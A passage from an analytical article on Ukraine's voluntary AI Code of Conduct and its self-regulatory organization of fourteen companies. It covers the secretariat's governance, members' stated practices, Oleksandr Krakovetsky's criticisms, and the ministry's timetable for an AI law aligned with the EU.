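The secretariat reads the reports, issues warnings and decides which cases to bring to the general meeting, so it matters whom it answers to. Descriptions of its role vary. *AI regulatory organization has appeared in Ukraine*, published by hi-tech.ua, says that CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association have control over the standards, whereas dev.ua reported that the companies would monitor compliance themselves with the two organizations' help. Both accounts are partly right, because the secretariat can warn a company by itself but only the members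 can exclude one.

CEDEM is the more independent of the two. It does not exist to represent technology companies, and its work on digital rights gives it a reason to care about the suspended driver. It also seems to do most of the administration, since its AI lawyer Olga Petriv said it performs the secretariat's functions and every contact address in the Memorandum is at CEDEM. However, CEDEM helped to initiate both the Code and the SRO, and it may receive part of the SRO's grants. Expelling members such as Grammarly and SoftServe would make the SRO harder to present to donors.

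The IT Ukraine Association has a clearer conflict of interest, since its job is to promote the industry that the secretariat supervises. Its AI Committee works on AI regulation and relations with the state, according to UNN's *SharksCode has joined the AI Committee of the IT Ukraine Association*. The association therefore helps companies influence the coming law while also helping to judge how well some of them behave in its absence. But it knows how these businesses work and may get franker answers than an outsider would.

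The severity of the conflict depends on which of the fourteen SRO members also belong to the association. The association's announcement lists all fourteen but does not identify which are its own members, and the Memorandum does not require anyone to disclose the overlap. UNN's *Leading IT companies united to create an AI ecosystem in Ukraine* names some of the companies that attended the AI Committee's first strategic session, such as N-iX and Sigma Software. None of the companies it names are SRO members, but others also attended. The Memorandum would not require the association's representatives to step aside if a member of the association came under suspicion.

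The Memorandum does not specify how many representatives each organization has or how to resolve disagreements between them. If CEDEM wanted to warn a company and the association did not, it is unclear who would prevail. The companies can settle such a dispute themselves, because the secretariat's composition is part of the Memorandum, which a simple majority can amend. Five companies at a meeting of eight could replace either organization or both.

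## What has happened since, and whether such commitments work

The members' first annual reports were due on 31 January 2026. The Memorandum has no clause on publishing them, so all fourteen companies could have met the deadline without anyone outside the SRO knowing.

The ministry's later statements do not show whether they did. When it summed up its preparations for an AI law in June 2026, the ministry reported that the regulatory sandbox had received 90 applications over the year and audited 15 AI products with the help of 23 experts, according to Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). The article's only information about the SRO is that fourteen companies had founded it.

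The companies may still have filed their reports, which go to the secretariat, not the ministry, and would be out of place in a news article about national AI policy. Others may also have joined since, because the figure of fourteen counts the founders. But outsiders have a count of audits for the sandbox and only a list of names for the SRO. The secretariat could help by publishing how many reports it received and how many warnings it issued, which would not reveal any company's secrets.

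### What members say they do

After the SRO's founding, Ukrainska Pravda asked members about ethical AI and quoted representatives of nine companies. Most talked about principles and risks, but a few described specific practices. The article includes no independent check of these claims.

Oleg Denys, a co-founder of SoftServe, said the company trains its staff to use AI safely. Its security, IT and legal teams, among others, check each product before it becomes part of the company's infrastructure. This sounds like a sensible way to choose tools for employees, but SoftServe also builds software for clients. Denys did not describe how it tests those systems for bias or whether the people they affect can challenge a decision.

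Uklon has internal policies on AI tools, according to its chief technical officer, Oleksandr Chumak. The company considers human control mandatory, especially in critical systems, but he did not specify which of its systems are critical.

MacPaw's example is easier to check. Volodymyr Kubytskyi, its head of AI, told Komersant Ukrainian in July 2025 that the company was still working out how to let users of Eney, its AI assistant for macOS, delete everything the system had stored about them. Full deletion on request would go further than Ukraine's personal data law, which gives people the right to have false or unlawfully processed data destroyed. Users can see whether the feature exists, and MacPaw could report on it without disclosing anything sensitive.

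Other members mainly described how they protect people from AI used by others. LUN's brand and business director, Denys Sudilkovsky, warned that fraudsters can now generate photographs or even a video tour of a flat that does not exist. LUN uses its own security measures and connects its products to Diia, the state's digital services platform. LetsData said it detects fake accounts. Both activities may be useful to the public, but the Code concerns how a company's own AI affects people.

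Even a complete set of good reports would not show that the Code had changed anything. Chumak presented Uklon's policies as experience the company could share with others, which suggests that Uklon did not need the SRO in order to write them. A company in that position could submit an impressive list of documents without changing any of its products. This would be hard to detect because companies use the reporting template to state when they last reviewed each document, not when or why they adopted it.

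The companies' reasons for joining also affect how well the commitments work. Oleksii Skrypka of EVE.calls called membership "an investment in trust", including that of the EU and international partners. Andrii Kusyi of LetsData hoped for more trust in Ukrainian AI on the global market. Kubytskyi told Komersant Ukrainian that the association could become an important partner of the state in shaping policy. A company can get much of this benefit by joining, whatever it does afterwards. Members would have a stronger incentive to keep improving if customers could see which of them had improved.

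### Krakovetsky's objections

The most detailed criticism in Ukrainska Pravda's article comes from Oleksandr Krakovetsky, chief executive of DevRain, chief technology officer of DonorUA and author of a book on generative AI. He thinks the initiative deserves support but would prefer specific standards and clear control mechanisms. Nobody in the article answers him directly, but the members and the ministry have made statements elsewhere that bear on his four objections.

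Krakovetsky argues that the companies did not really create a new organization, but signed a memorandum that has no legal force and mainly draws attention to the subject. He is right that the state has given the self-regulatory organization (SRO) no powers, and it is probably not a legal entity. But "declarative" describes the 2024 Declaration better than the Memorandum, which has rules for reports, warnings and exclusion.

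Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation holds that the voluntary stage has to come first. Its draft *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (English translation) would introduce binding requirements once practices and compliance mechanisms are mature enough. The ministry thus accepts that the Code lacks legal force and treats it as preparation for binding rules. Its position would be more persuasive if it had explained how it will measure maturity.

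Krakovetsky says that ethics, unlike law, has no clear and universal criteria. He asks whether a company acts unethically if it uses services from OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney while copyright holders are suing those providers. He also asks whether automating the design of advertising banners is acceptable if designers lose their jobs.

The Code has no rule for a company that buys access to a model whose developer is in court. Its closest provision on jobs is a commitment to a "fair distribution of benefits", which it does not define.

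MacPaw told Komersant Ukrainian that the Code's practical examples help companies understand how to apply the principles. They probably do help a company looking for ideas. They are less useful to a commission deciding whether a member has broken the Code, because a company can reject any particular example and choose another, which is Krakovetsky's strongest objection.

He says some of the provisions are legal requirements, not ethics. He cites Ukraine's personal data law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, and HIPAA, an American law on health information. His point is largely true of the duties on personal data and intellectual property, but less so of those on testing, bias and human review. The foreign laws also do not cover every Ukrainian company, so a firm that sells only in Ukraine may first encounter some of these ideas in the Code.

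Kubytskyi sees the overlap as useful. He wants companies to write internal policies now that will be compatible with future legislation. That is a reasonable purpose for a voluntary code, but it means the Code's success depends partly on how closely those policies match the eventual law.

Krakovetsky fears that following all the principles would turn any real project into "an excessively long and expensive process". He doubts that Ukrainian companies with limited resources can manage it when even OpenAI and Meta are not transparent enough about how they train and test their models. The ministry's draft strategy gives this concern some support, noting that many small and medium-sized businesses cannot easily pay for computing and licences and are unsure what EU rules will require of them.

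The Code's one-example rule removes most of this cost on paper, since one inexpensive measure can be enough to comply. Krakovetsky's estimate is for a company that follows everything in the Code. The Code's principles seem to require this, but its compliance test does not.

The result is unfair to companies that take the Code seriously. One member might spend months testing its product for bias and building an appeals process, while another only adds a notice to its chatbot. Both can call themselves members in good standing, and a customer reading the public list cannot tell which did more.

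Krakovetsky also thinks that well-known companies have little interest in breaking ethical or legal norms, because their greatest risk is to their reputation. If so, the SRO mostly supervises companies that already had a reason to behave well. The attackers and fraudsters he worries about will not apply for membership, so he wants the state as well as the industry to take countermeasures.

### Certification instead of promises

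Krakovetsky proposes instead to certify AI products according to their risk, much as other systems do for games and medicines. Developers could assess low-risk products internally, while products that affect people's lives and safety would need independent verification and a certificate. Companies could still design their own quality controls, but independent industry benchmarks would test their products for problems such as bias and manipulation.

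This would treat Gametree.me's app for finding gaming partners very differently from software used in medicine. The Code makes that distinction only in general terms. However, "lives and safety" is too narrow a boundary. Skrypka gave Ukrainska Pravda the examples of a lender that refuses credit because of the applicant's type of device and a recruitment program that repeats a company's past biases. Both can do serious harm, though neither is likely to injure anyone.

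Some members seem to agree with Krakovetsky about outside checks. Mariana Tataryn of WINSTARS.AI called for self-regulation through transparent codes and independent audits, and Kusyi listed audits and regular reporting among the rules LetsData wanted to set with its colleagues. The Memorandum permits audits but does not require them. The members could change this by a simple majority.

Full certification would take longer. The Ministry of Digital Transformation acknowledges in its Ukrainian draft of the strategy that high-risk systems cannot be certified to the EU Act's requirements until Ukraine adopts national standards. The English version of its accompanying *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* sets a target of at least ten standards harmonized with European ones by December 2027.

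Qualified auditors may be just as scarce. The draft strategy counts 243 Ukrainian AI companies in 2023. If the sandbox kept auditing 15 products a year, it would need about 16 years to audit one from each. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation intends to expand the sandbox, but its Ukrainian drafts differ on how quickly. The strategy aims for 50 participating projects in 2028 and 200 in 2030, whereas the ministry's 2026 operational plan, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту*, calls for 200 tested projects by June 2028.

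### Voluntary commitments elsewhere

American and European experience helps explain what a code can do without a law behind it, though the companies involved are much larger than the Ukrainian ones. Ukrainska Pravda recounts that in July 2023 seven leading AI developers accepted voluntary commitments proposed by the American government. These included letting independent experts test their products, a point on which they promised more than the Ukrainian companies did.

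Both arrangements rely on reputation, but reputation probably works differently for a mid-sized Ukrainian firm. Journalists and researchers watch the largest AI developers closely and can compare their conduct with their promises. Few people outside Ukraine are likely to examine Gametree.me or Yieldy as closely. Business customers may put more pressure on these firms. An EU company that buys a component from a Ukrainian supplier has its own legal duties and can ask for evidence before signing a contract.

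The EU is a closer comparison because it combines voluntary codes with a binding law. In July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the European Commission's code of practice for AI. The company considered the European approach too strict, according to Komersant Ukrainian, which cited TechCrunch. Companies that refuse to sign the code must still obey the AI Act, so the Commission can ask for more in the code than some companies will accept.

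Ukraine's drafters did not have this advantage. A company that found the Code too demanding could stay out, and no AI law would apply to it. This may be one reason the Code has such a low threshold for compliance. The low threshold made joining easy but made membership a weaker signal of good practice.

Binding rules do not always last longer than voluntary commitments. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order setting requirements for AI safety and testing, and President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025. A Ukrainian law would be harder to abandon as long as the country wants to join the EU.

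A voluntary code also applies only to companies that sign it. The fourteen founders are equivalent to less than 6% of the 243 AI companies counted in 2023. The ministry wants 75% of enterprises with at least ten employees to use AI by 2030, compared with about 5% now. If it comes close to that target, most of the companies using AI to make decisions about people will be ordinary banks, shops and employers. The SRO is designed for companies that develop AI or have some expertise in it, and fourteen of them seem unlikely to set the standard for everyone else by example.

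### From self-regulation to a law

The pressure for a law now comes largely from EU accession. In March 2026 Ukraine received the European Commission's conditions for every cluster of the negotiations, including a requirement to align its AI legislation with European standards, as Sud.ua reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). A national programme for adapting Ukrainian law to EU law followed in April and includes a separate law on AI.

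The working group that met in June has more than 100 participants, including members of parliament, officials, civil society organizations and Ukrainian and international experts. At its first meeting, under a parliamentary committee, it discussed the concept and structure of the bill and preparations for a future regulator. About a week later, Sud.ua reported that the ministry had announced it was moving from self-regulation to developing a full law.

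The ministry was more cautious in September. Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer at its WINWIN AI Centre of Excellence, met the AI Committee of the IT Ukraine Association and said that legislation would follow only after the ministry had helped companies prepare for the EU's rules, according to the association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because officials can draft a law while companies prepare, but they give companies different impressions of how soon they will face binding duties.

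The association's announcement does not mention the Code or the SRO, although the meeting was about preparing companies for the Act and the association is part of the SRO's secretariat. It discusses how members could contribute to new regulation. Influencing the law may now matter more to the industry than developing the voluntary system that was supposed to prepare companies for it.

The draft strategy and its operational plan set out a timetable:

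| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The ministry submits an AI bill to the Cabinet |
| June 2027 | A bill on a Unified Digital Regulator, which would supervise the AI market, reaches the Cabinet |
| December 2027 | The ministry's website offers a voluntary assessment based on HUDERIA |
| 2028–2030 | The AI law takes effect and the regulator begins full supervision |

These dates are provisional. The Ukrainian versions of both documents have blank spaces for the date and number of the Cabinet's approval. The strategy also has a second set of dates, which puts full alignment with the EU Act in 2027–2030. Submitting a bill to the Cabinet is an early step, since parliament still has to pass it.

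The White Paper argued against an early law because Ukraine could not afford a capable regulator in wartime. The accession commitments have since made a law more urgent, but the new drafts still list the state's limited capacity to supervise AI as one of the main threats.

The Code's future in the meantime is unclear. Both drafts of the strategy include voluntary codes among the tools for 2026–2028. The English draft also promises to update and implement the Code as a foundation for responsible practice. The Ukrainian draft, which appears to be later, omits this promise from the corresponding task, but still describes the Code as part of the first, voluntary stage and lists its signing by leading companies among the steps already taken. In both versions of the operational plan, the measures for responsible AI include the HUDERIA assessment but nothing on the Code.

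The ministry's targets for responsible AI have also narrowed. The English draft sets a target for 100% of high-risk systems to undergo a formal risk assessment by 2030. The Ukrainian draft keeps only a target for transparency information about AI in the public sector. Neither draft has a target for how well private companies follow the Code.

One proposal in the Ukrainian draft could make the Code more useful before parliament passes the law. The state would classify AI systems by risk, using a national scale based on the EU Act and adapted to wartime conditions. The Code currently leaves companies to devise their own scale. If its members adopted the national one, they could keep the one-example rule for a low-risk chatbot and require testing and an appeal to a human for software that rejects job applicants.
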